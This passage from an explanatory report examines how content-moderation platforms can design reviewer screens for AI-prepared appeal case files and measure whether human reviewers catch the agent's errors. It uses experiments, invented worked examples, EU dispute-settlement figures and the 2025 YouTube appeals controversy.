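The most relevant experiment on showing evidence instead of a verdict comes from Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*. They trained a small language model to point out what an existing judgement had missed. The model receives a text and somebody's earlier label for it, and names features of the text that should change the best decision. During training, it earns a reward for features that are present in the text and useful beyond the label. When accuracy is the goal, the value of these signals is

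$$V=E\left[\max_d P(d\text{ is correct}\mid\text{label, signals})\right]-E\left[\max_d P(d\text{ is correct}\mid\text{label})\right]$$

where *d* is the decision. The last term is the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who knows only the existing label, and the term before it is the accuracy of one who also has the signals. In Guo and colleagues' moderation data, the label alone gave 84.7% and the signals raised this to 87.8%. Most of the gain came from the signal "promotes or condones violence".

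They then ran a preregistered experiment, with the analysis plan fixed in advance. Each of 232 people in the United States judged whether the final response was toxic in 28 conversations between a person and a language model. The correct answer was the majority vote of a large pool of annotators. Participants judged seven conversations under each of four conditions, in an order that varied from person to person, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. In every condition, they saw the conversation and an existing label from one demographic group within the annotator pool.

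| Help in addition to the existing label | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| Features of the text, chosen without regard to the label | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| Short explained signals about what the label may have missed | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |
| A direct AI label, "toxic" or "not toxic" | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |

The explained signals, which came with an excerpt from the conversation and one sentence of explanation, raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The direct AI label did not help, although in theory it contained at least as much useful information. Features chosen without regard to the label did not help either. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the evidence bearing on a possible mistake in the existing judgement, rather than just on having some evidence on the screen.

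This supports giving reviewers a specific passage and a reason to look at it, but it provides less evidence about removing the verdict than it first appears to, because every condition included a human label and a signal such as "promotes violence" is also close to a verdict.

The low scores also raise doubt about whether the experiment applies to over-reliance. The existing label was right about 85% of the time in the dataset, so if the conversations in the experiment were typical, people who simply copied it would have outscored all four groups. Participants evidently did not defer much to either label. The experiment therefore shows how to get people to use good information they would otherwise ignore, rather than how to get them to resist a misleading case file. The benefit also varied widely between participants.

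In an appeal, the existing judgement is the removal, so the agent could look for evidence that the removal record doesn't take into account, such as "At 0:27 she asks recipients to go to the police". But this method can miss things too. When Guo and colleagues showed a cardiologist signals from a medical version of the system, the cardiologist noticed that the signals left out a patient's history of heart problems.

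Leaving out the recommendation can make decisions less accurate when the agent is right. In the German experiment on reporting illegal content, people did better with a single suggestion than with balanced arguments when the AI was right. A platform could keep some of that advantage by recording the agent's recommendation without showing it to the reviewer. If the reviewer's decision differed from the recommendation, the appeal would go to a second reviewer who sees neither. If this happened in 5% of 10,000 daily appeals and each extra review took five minutes, the extra reviews would take about 42 hours a day. This process would not catch errors that the agent and the first reviewer both make.

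### The best case for each side

A case file that gives the strongest argument for each outcome makes it harder for one impression to dominate the reviewer's judgment. The best evidence is the German experiment, in which wrong AI output did much less harm with balanced arguments than with a single suggestion.

The arguments also took longer to read. The median time was 32 seconds higher when the AI was right, which would add about 89 hours a day across 10,000 daily appeals. And if the agent always has to fill both columns, an easy case can look close. For the shopkeeper's video, the argument for removal is that her words include a target and a day. The agent should be able to point out that this argument fails if the words are a quotation, rather than present it as equally strong as the evidence of the letter.

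Some researchers have proposed going further with "antagonistic AI", which would bluntly challenge the user's assumptions. Passerini and colleagues find the idea intriguing but untested, and they warn that overly critical feedback can lead people to disregard the system. A reviewer who had to answer objections on every appeal, even one about a football joke, would probably stop reading them.

### Explanations, sources and uncertainty

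Showing reviewers the agent's reasoning so they can find flaws in it often fails to limit over-reliance, because a plausible explanation also makes a wrong conclusion easier to accept. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

A link that plays the video from 0:02, where the letter appears, meets that condition because it takes only a few seconds to check. In another study cited in *AI Watchdog*, showing part of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it further. This suggests that such links should cover the whole argument.

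The platform could also prevent reviewers from deciding until they have opened the sources. Nobody seems to have tested this on case files, and a click does not prove that anybody read the page. If the file has twelve links, a reviewer with a quota will open and close them as fast as possible. Requiring only one or two decisive sources seems more sensible, and the screen can show the relevant passage so that reviewers don't have to click. At 20 seconds per appeal, that would take about 56 hours of reviewers' time a day. Because the agent chooses these sources, the reviewer also needs free access to the rest of the thread.

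Marking uncertainty can direct the reviewer's attention in a similar way if each mark is attached to a particular claim. The reviewer can learn what to check from a note such as "the word at 0:09 is unclear in the recording", but not from "Confidence 0.97". According to Passerini and colleagues, software can estimate uncertainty from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, by asking the model, or by comparing several answers to the same question.

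All of these can fail when the model is consistently wrong, as when the three copies of GPT-4o in the Korean moderation system agreed on a wrong answer. If the agent never found the photograph of the letter, it also can't mark a claim about it as uncertain. Too many warnings would bring back alert fatigue, so the screen should show only warnings that could change the outcome.

### Reasons that cite the evidence

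Before closing the case, the reviewer could write a sentence or two explaining the decision. The German experiment showed that a well-written reason does not guarantee a good decision, so the reason should cite the evidence itself, such as a specific time in the video or a particular comment, and never the agent's summary. A reviewer could write "The file indicates a credible threat" without watching the video, but would have to watch at least some of it to write "She reads from a letter visible at 0:02."

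This rule has apparently not been tested either, and reviewers could still copy the times from the file. Hiding the summary while they write would make copying less convenient. The rule should also apply whether reviewers follow the file or go against it, because following it becomes the quicker choice if they have to write a reason only when they disagree.

At a minute per appeal, writing reasons would take the full 167 hours a day, making it the most time-consuming step here. Some of that time would replace other work, since EU law already requires a reasoned decision for the user. An agent could turn the reviewer's two sentences into a complete letter, as long as it adds no arguments of its own.

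### Time, authority and language

These arrangements help only if reviewers have time to use them. A researcher at the University of Queensland (2025) interviewed moderators in India who routinely had to assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds. They commonly chose whichever decision took the least time. At that pace, a reviewer could not finish watching the shopkeeper's 40-second video. These moderators handled general content review, and appeals teams may have more time, but a quota that counts only finished cases would also push appeals reviewers towards the quickest decision.

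*Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a review of research on moderation, identifies 14 factors that influence whether people are meaningfully involved in partly automated decisions, and finds that researchers do not yet understand these influences well enough. The code of conduct by Kettemann and colleagues, including Mahlow, turns similar concerns into ten principles. It calls for human review of every appeal, functions that let people override the software, and expert groups for complex cases. It also makes the organisation, rather than individual moderators, responsible for a fair system.

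An appeals reviewer needs to be able to use the "restore" button without being penalized for overriding the agent. If a reviewer's quality score falls with every disagreement, the reviewer has a career incentive to agree. The score should depend on whether the decision was right, and time spent waiting for an answer from the user should not count against the reviewer.

Reviewers of account closures may also need options between confirming the closure and restoring the account. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the permanent ban, but it found that Meta lacked a clear framework for such decisions and had no penalty between ordinary strikes and permanent closure. It suggested that a long but temporary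 suspension might be fairer where there are mitigating factors.

The case also shows that a reviewer given a file about only one post can decide correctly on that post while a threat elsewhere on the account stays up. After the journalist complained through contacts at Meta, staff removed a post making sexual allegations about her and gave the account a strike. The company identified the posts with the bullseye only after employees escalated her complaints again.

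The moderators in India judged posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East. A German speaker should decide the shopkeeper's appeal if one is available, preferably one who also knows how such threats are usually reported in Germany. Kettemann and colleagues recommend training on regional contexts and a continuously updated collection of new terms, symbols and memes. If nobody who speaks the right language is free, waiting a day may be better than deciding from a translation, unless the delay puts someone in danger.

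Some cases need a specialist even when the reviewer speaks the language. One example is the video of the speech in which a Pakistani politician said that public officials, including himself, should be hanged. Meta's automated systems flagged it 45 times as possible incitement, and two of Meta's reviewers disagreed about it before specialists let it stay. The Oversight Board later agreed with the specialists.

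If Meta had used only one reviewer, the result would have depended on who got the case. The second opinion showed that the case was difficult. A platform would miss this if both reviewers followed the same slanted file. An appeals reviewer should therefore work independently of whoever made the original decision, and if they disagree, the case should go to a specialist instead of a third quick vote. The 45 flags would also need to be presented carefully, because they all came from automated systems assessing the same video, and Passerini and colleagues warn that people can mistake repeated information for new evidence.

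### Spending the time where mistakes cost most

A platform cannot give every appeal seven minutes and a specialist. An extra minute is most valuable where the file is likely to mislead, the reviewer is likely to notice with more time, and a wrong decision would do serious harm:

$$\text{value of a minute}=P(\text{file misleads})\times\text{increase in chance of catching it}\times\text{harm avoided}$$

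Account closures usually score high on harm. The Next Web (2026) describes a family business run from Portugal that lost its account over alleged fraud. Meta rejected the appeal a week later and said no further review was possible. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. In comments to the Oversight Board, users described losing friends, customers and income, and some said strangers had taken over their accounts before Meta closed them.

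Giving priority to every account closure adds little time to each review if closures make up most of the appeals. On Facebook in the EU, they accounted for about 63% of appeals over accounts and ordinary content in the first half of 2025. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 appeals a day in that proportion, 6,300 over closures and 3,700 over posts, and has 500 reviewer-hours, enough for three minutes each. Cutting the post appeals to 90 seconds each would give each closure just under four minutes.

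In this invented example, the platform has to divide the account closures further. It separates accounts that have been used for years or are tied to a business from the rest, and it gives more time to posts that may involve physical danger.

| Type of appeal | Number a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post | 3,200 | 1.5 | 80 |
| Post that may involve danger to someone | 500 | 5 | 42 |
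| Closure of an account with little history | 4,300 | 2 | 143 |
| Closure of an established account | 2,000 | 7 | 233 |

The total is still about 500 hours, but users with the most to lose get more than twice the average review time. The categories depend on possible harm, not the agent's confidence, because an agent that is confidently wrong about an account closure would otherwise send the user to the fastest queue.

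Routing can put cases in the wrong queue. A new account may be somebody's only contact with a sick relative, and a joke in an unfamiliar dialect may go into the queue for ordinary posts. Reviewers need to be able to move a case into a slower queue without losing credit for it. Kettemann and colleagues suggest also using signs of complexity, such as irony, regional idioms, religious symbols or a link to an election, and giving more attention to posts with several of them. Routing is one of the open questions in the Oversight Board's inquiry into language models in moderation.

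### The reviewer's screen for the shopkeeper's video

Because the video concerns a possible arson attack, the platform would put the appeal in the five-minute group and assign a German-speaking reviewer. The screen could then reveal the case in the following order, though the times are guesses.

| Order | What the reviewer sees or does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The full video, the caption, the comments and the rule on threats with its exception for reporting them. The removal label is hidden. | 60 |
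| 2 | The shopkeeper's own words: "I only read out the letter. I wanted to warn the others." | 10 |
| 3 | A provisional choice between "restore", "keep down" and "can't tell yet", with a note of what would settle it | 15 |
| 4 | The agent's best evidence for each outcome. The clips from 0:02 and 0:27 play beside the claims they support. | 30 |
| 5 | Unclear words, searches that found nothing and open questions, with buttons to ask the user or a specialist | 20 |
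| 6 | The removal record and the precedents, with the difference between each precedent and this case | 20 |
| 7 | The final decision and a reason that cites the video or the thread. The summary is hidden. | 45 |

This adds up to three minutes and 20 seconds, which leaves some time to look around the account. If the reviewer asks the shopkeeper for a picture of the letter, the case pauses until she replies and then returns to the same reviewer. The screen does not show her earlier copyright removal, because it is irrelevant to whether the video is a threat. In an appeal over an account closed for repeated violations, the history would belong near the top of the screen.

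The reviewer might write: "Restore. She reads from a printed letter visible at 0:02 and tells recipients to go to the police at 0:27." The shopkeeper would understand that reason, and another reviewer could check it in seconds.

A reviewer with 90 seconds for an ordinary post would have to skip some of these steps. The reviewer should still see the post and the user's words first. The ban on citing the summary should also stay, since a reason can be as short as "joke about Saturday's match, see the post above". The provisional judgement and the full list of precedents are easier to drop.

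### Errors that remain

Changing the order in which the reviewer sees information cannot recover a match announcement that the club deleted before the agent searched. A button for asking the user helps only if the reviewer suspects that something is missing and the user knows the answer. A better screen also cannot reveal errors that are visible only when many files are compared, or change a rule that fails the frightened shopkeeper who posted the letter without comment.

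A second opinion also can't correct a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares with the agent. A reviewer who has never heard "bury" used about a football match may read the thread, write down a first judgement, and then find it confirmed by a case file that makes the same mistake.

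## Measuring whether the human decision improves outcomes

If the agent and the reviewer both misread "bury" in a comment about football, the platform's log records that the reviewer agreed with the agent's case file. The entry would be the same if the file had been right and the reviewer had checked every line. To find out whether reviewers improve decisions, the platform needs to know which files were wrong, and it can't learn that from the reviewers' decisions alone.

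### Why agreement rates are uninformative

The agreement rate is the share of appeals in which the reviewer reaches the outcome that the case file supports. In an invented example, an agent prepares 1,000 appeals, and its files support the right outcome in 900. Two reviewers each decide all 1,000 appeals, and each overrides the file 50 times.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
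| Wrong files corrected | 40 | 10 |
| Right files spoiled | 10 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 930 | 870 |

Accepting every file unread would produce 900 correct decisions. The first reviewer therefore adds 30 correct decisions, while the second makes outcomes worse than having no reviewer.

The agreement rate limits how much the reviewers can have changed accuracy. With 5% overrides, the final accuracy in this example could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. With 1% overrides, it would be between 89% and 91%, so human review could have added at most one percentage point.

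Two other measures separate the reviewers:

$$\text{catch rate}=\frac{\text{wrong files overridden}}{\text{all wrong files}}\qquad\text{spoil rate}=\frac{\text{right files overridden}}{\text{all right files}}$$

The first reviewer corrects 40% of the agent's errors (the catch rate) and wrongly overrides 1.1% of its sound cases (the spoil rate). The second corrects 10% and wrongly overrides 4.4%. A platform needs both rates, because a reviewer who overrode every case would correct every error but also override every sound case. It should also calculate them separately for account closures and for each language, because an overall average could hide a serious problem in one of these groups.

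The example assumes only two possible outcomes. If reviewers can also choose a temporary suspension, an override may replace one wrong outcome with another, so the platform has to check the final decision as well as the override.

### Rating the lean of a file without a recommendation

To count overrides, the platform has to know which way each file leans. If a file has no suggested outcome, three people can read it without seeing the original post or the final decision. Each rates which way the file seems to lean, from "clearly restore" through "neither" to "clearly keep down", and the platform uses the median rating. The poor file on the shopkeeper's video would still be rated "clearly keep down" if its last sentence were removed.

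If the middle rating is "neither", there is nothing to override, so the platform leaves that file out of the catch and spoil rates but still checks whether the decision was correct. If the three people often disagree about the lean, the override figures aren't very reliable.

The platform could instead use a recommendation that the agent recorded but did not show the reviewer. However, the agent's summary can still push the reviewer towards the opposite decision. A language model could rate which decision each file favours, provided that its ratings match people's on a sample.

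### Blind re-review by experts

The platform also needs a trustworthy answer to compare with the reviewer's decision. The best available is usually a blind re-review, in which a second person decides the same appeal without seeing the case file or the first outcome. This person should be an expert who speaks the language, knows the current policy, and has perhaps twenty minutes for each appeal. The expert must also search the thread and account from scratch, because material the agent collected would have the same gaps as the case file.

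Re-reviewing only the overrides would miss the AI errors that the reviewer agreed with. Suppose the first reviewer's pattern continues over 10,000 appeals, with 500 overrides and 9,500 agreements. Experts re-decide 200 of the overrides and find 160 (80%) correct. They also re-decide 400 of the agreements and find 25 wrong. At those rates, the reviewer corrected 400 of the AI's errors and agreed with about 594 others, a catch rate of roughly 40%.

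The estimate is still rough. With 25 errors in a sample of 400, the true share of wrong agreements could plausibly be from 3.9% to 8.6%, which would put the catch rate between about 33% and 52%. The 600 re-reviews would take 200 hours. If a re-review reveals a wrong decision, the platform should also correct it for the user.

Experts will disagree about some appeals, so two experts should decide each case independently before comparing reasons. Comparing reasons will resolve some disagreements, such as when one expert missed a comment that the other saw. Other disagreements come from an unclear rule. Settling those by majority vote would mark one answer as correct even though another panel might have decided the opposite.

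The platform can mark appeals on which experts disagree as contested and report the reviewer's accuracy as a range. Suppose experts disagree on 80 of 1,000 appeals, and the reviewer matches them on 874 of the other 920. The reviewer's accuracy is 95% on those 920 appeals. Over all 1,000, it is 87.4% if every contested decision counts as wrong and 95.4% if every one counts as right. The platform can also check whether reviewers agree with the case file on contested appeals much more often than the experts do.

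### Planted-error tests

Blind re-review takes hundreds of expert decisions to find a few dozen real errors. In a planted-error test, the platform inserts the errors, so it knows where they are. The study of physicians checking faulty drafts of messages to patients used this method.

The platform starts with closed appeals on which experts agreed. For each, it prepares an accurate case file and a second version with one error added. It might remove the match announcement, insert last year's rule, or change "she reads from a letter" to "she says". The best errors to use are modeled on mistakes the agent has actually made. The evidence that exposes the error has to remain where a careful reviewer could find it, because otherwise nobody could pass the test.

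Some planted files should wrongly favour restoring a real threat. Otherwise, reviewers could score well by restoring more posts. Other reviewers receive the sound versions of the planted files, and their decisions provide the spoil rate.

Planted files should also be rare, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are uncommon, and the test should reproduce that. If planted files make up 1% of a queue of 10,000 appeals a day, reviewers will get through 200 of them in two days. That is enough to assess the review process, but each of 70 reviewers would see only about three, far too few to grade individuals.

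A test like this must not affect real users, so the platform needs several safeguards:

- The test uses copies of closed appeals, and the reviewer's decision has no connection to any live post or account.
- If the reviewer asks the user a question, test staff answer it from the original record.
- The platform removes personal details that the decision doesn't require.
- Test decisions stay out of the precedent library and the published statistics.
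- Reviewers know that tests take place but not when, and a missed error does not affect their pay.

If reviewers catch 56 of the 200 planted errors, the catch rate is 28%. The usual approximation for the 95% interval, where *p* is the catch rate and *n* the number of planted files, is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=0.28\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.28\times0.72}{200}}\approx0.28\pm0.06$$

or about 22% to 34%. With only 50 files, the interval would run from 16% to 40%. A platform that divides its 200 files equally among four kinds of error therefore learns little about each kind. The formula also treats every file as independent. If a few careless reviewers account for most of the misses, the uncertainty is larger.

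The catch rate also depends heavily on which errors the platform chooses. A platform that plants only obvious contradictions will get a flattering result.

### A randomised comparison

Planted errors show how reviewers handle bad files, but not how well they would decide without any file. To find that out, a platform could randomly assign incoming appeals to three groups:

- Reviewers in the first group get the full case file.
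- Those in the second get the evidence, rule and precedents without the summary or recommendation. Raters check that this version really has little or no lean.
- Those in the third get only the post, the user's appeal and the search tools.

Every appeal gets a human decision. Each reviewer works in all three groups on different days, so that one group doesn't get the best reviewers. The agent prepares a file for every appeal, even if no reviewer will see it, and experts then re-decide all the appeals blind. The platform can then compare the groups on the appeals where the agent's file was wrong. The results below are invented, with 1,000 appeals in each group, 100 of which have wrong files.

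| | Full file | File without a lean | No file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the agent's file was right | 98.9% | 96% | 92% |
| Correct when the agent's file was wrong | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Correct overall | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| Minutes per appeal | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The outcome the agent favors would be correct in 90% of these appeals. The platform can calculate this without letting the agent decide any of them. Reviewers with the full file would therefore do better than the agent alone or reviewers without a file, and would take a quarter of the time that reviewers without a file need. But users whose files were wrong would have had a much better chance of a correct decision if the reviewer had not seen the file.

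The 30-point gap between 40% and 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one-point gap between 93% and 92% could easily be. Choosing between the first two designs on overall accuracy would require a much larger trial, and even this one would take experts 1,000 hours at twenty minutes an appeal.

If reviewers without the agent's file had only two minutes, they would probably do worse, and the trial would make the agent look better than it is. The platform should let them take the time they need and report how long they took.

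### Out-of-court rulings

All of these tests rely on the platform to examine itself honestly. In the EU, out-of-court dispute bodies provide an outside check. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares the first reports from these bodies, including User Rights in Berlin. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives the figures for a larger body. The reported share of rulings against platforms varies widely depending on what each source counts.

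| Source | What it counts | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 2,907 decisions after reviewing the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | All 10,285 decisions, including defaults | 88% |
| Eder and colleagues | User Rights, cases with a substantive review | 72.1% |
| Eder and colleagues | User Rights, all concluded cases | 84.4% |
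| *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* | 7,770 decisions in platforms' own reports, second half of 2025 | 85.5% |

Defaults explain much of the difference. If a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user without seeing it, and did so in 7,378 cases. Where User Rights expected a platform to supply restricted content, it based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the complainant. A platform that defaults has failed to cooperate, but its original removal may still have been correct. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success.

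Platforms sometimes have reasons for withholding content. YouTube sent no content to the Appeals Centre between November 2024 and August 2025. It argued that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to Black Belt News Network. The two have since reached an agreement, and YouTube has sent its first material.

The cases that get a full review are far from typical. Platforms received about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. About three quarters of the Appeals Centre's reviewed cases concerned posts that a platform had left up, and three civil society groups supplied more than 1,000 of them. The groups won 68% of the cases they supplied, but they chose those cases to document hate speech. For posts removed under rules on violence and crime, which would cover the shopkeeper's video, the centre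 reviewed only 20 cases and overturned 12. It overturned 35% of the account suspensions it could review, but there were fewer than 150 of these among more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

In 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, the platform reversed its own decision at the start of the proceedings, which further complicates the count.

A platform could get a more useful figure by sending an outside body a random sample of closed appeals with all the content, which would remove both the selection and the defaults. The rulings would still not show whether the agent or the reviewer caused each error, so the platform would have to compare them with its own case files.

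### How reliable platforms' reports are

Platforms' reports to the EU are the other main public source, and their figures often conflict. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports for the second half of 2025 with 630 million records of individual decisions in the EU's database. The totals should match for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules. Facebook's were fairly close, at 172 million in the report and 184 million in the database. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions on user content, but the database contained only 170,000.

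The records are also unreliable on whether a person took part. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X typically acted on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram still marked no records as fully automated. X scored lowest of the eight platforms for its database records but tied for highest for its reports, possibly because separate teams prepare them.

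A moderation system can have high accuracy and still miss many violations. Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated moderation but a recall of 52%, which means the systems found only about half of the violations. Both figures can be right when violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a system that misses half of the violations and makes no other errors is right 99.95% of the time. A high agreement rate can hide missed errors in the same way.

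Outsiders can't calculate a catch rate from the reports because they give only the number of decisions that a platform upheld or reversed on appeal.

### The dispute over YouTube's appeals

In November 2025 creators accused YouTube of letting software reject their appeals. YouTube states on its help pages that a human reviews each appeal. On 8 November its support account told a creator who had been waiting since 1 October that appeals "are manually reviewed so it can take time to get a response". According to PPC Land, other creators posted evidence of rejections within two to five minutes. One objected that no human could check a 45-minute video in three minutes. PPC Land later recounted that Nani Josh, an animator with 650,000 subscribers, had reported a rejection after five minutes.

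Before this dispute, YouTube had explained why its decisions can be quick. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Answers Questions About Community Guidelines Appeals* reports that reviewers go to the moment that led to the restriction instead of watching the whole video. A three-minute review is therefore plausible when an appeal concerns one scene, but less plausible for a channel closed as spam, where the reviewer may have to compare many videos.

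Some of the fast rejections may also have been replies to repeat appeals. YouTube reviews only one appeal per closed channel and answers later ones with an automated email, according to PPC Land. That would not explain a five-minute rejection of a first appeal.

On 13 November YouTube announced that its staff had looked again at hundreds of social media posts and the channels concerned. They upheld the vast majority of closures, overturned a handful, and found no bugs. YouTube gave no exact numbers, and nothing in the reported statement suggests that the staff were unaware of the earlier outcome. More importantly, the check couldn't show whether a human had reviewed the appeals, because software could correctly reject an appeal without any person reading it.

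The creators' evidence has similar limits. In December YouTube closed the channel of a Pokémon creator, SplashPlate, apparently because a banned channel had copied one of his videos. YouTube's support staff called the closure final, but the company reversed it a day later, after the case drew wide attention. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes other channels restored after their owners' posts spread on X. These reversals show that YouTube made mistakes and that publicity may have helped some users. They don't show that a human decision would have prevented the mistakes, because a person who trusted a faulty automated match could have made them too.

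Some of the other evidence was even weaker. Creators traced YouTube's support messages to Sprinklr, an AI-powered customer service tool. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported this under a headline about YouTube admitting that AI handles appeals, but in the article YouTube acknowledges only using the tool to route support messages and offer prewritten replies. YouTube maintains that a person chooses or writes each answer.

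Both sides could be partly right. If a reviewer spends forty seconds on a prepared case file and clicks "reject", YouTube can truthfully call that a manual review, but the creator can't tell it from an automated one. A long wait doesn't prove that the review was careful, because an appeal can spend five weeks in a queue and then be reviewed for ten seconds.

### Records that could settle such a dispute

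YouTube's internal records could show what happened to each appeal, if it keeps them in enough detail.

| Record | What it could establish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the case | Whether a person opened the appeal before the rejection went out, and for how long | The reviewer may have left the window open without reading |
| Sources opened | Which videos the reviewer played, and which parts | The reviewer may have clicked through them only to satisfy the log |
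| Reasons written | Whether the reviewer addressed the user's objection | An agent may have drafted the text |
| Overrides | Whether reviewers ever departed from the file on quick cases | A very accurate agent would also produce few overrides |

If the log showed that nobody opened Josh's appeal during those five minutes, the rejection was automated. But if a reviewer played several of the videos for three minutes and then wrote a specific reason, a person did review the appeal, however quickly. The log would have to record each step as it happened and separate the reviewer's words from the agent's draft. Uber could not provide convincing proof of this kind in the Amsterdam case.

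An independent auditor could examine a random sample of rejections issued within five minutes and report how many had a human reviewer, how long each review took, and what the reviewer opened. YouTube wouldn't have to publish the logs themselves. The auditor should choose the sample, because YouTube could otherwise pick its most careful reviews.

Detailed logs also let managers monitor moderators second by second. If a platform set a target for time spent on each case, reviewers could meet it by letting a video play while they did something else, and the logs would no longer show how closely they had looked.
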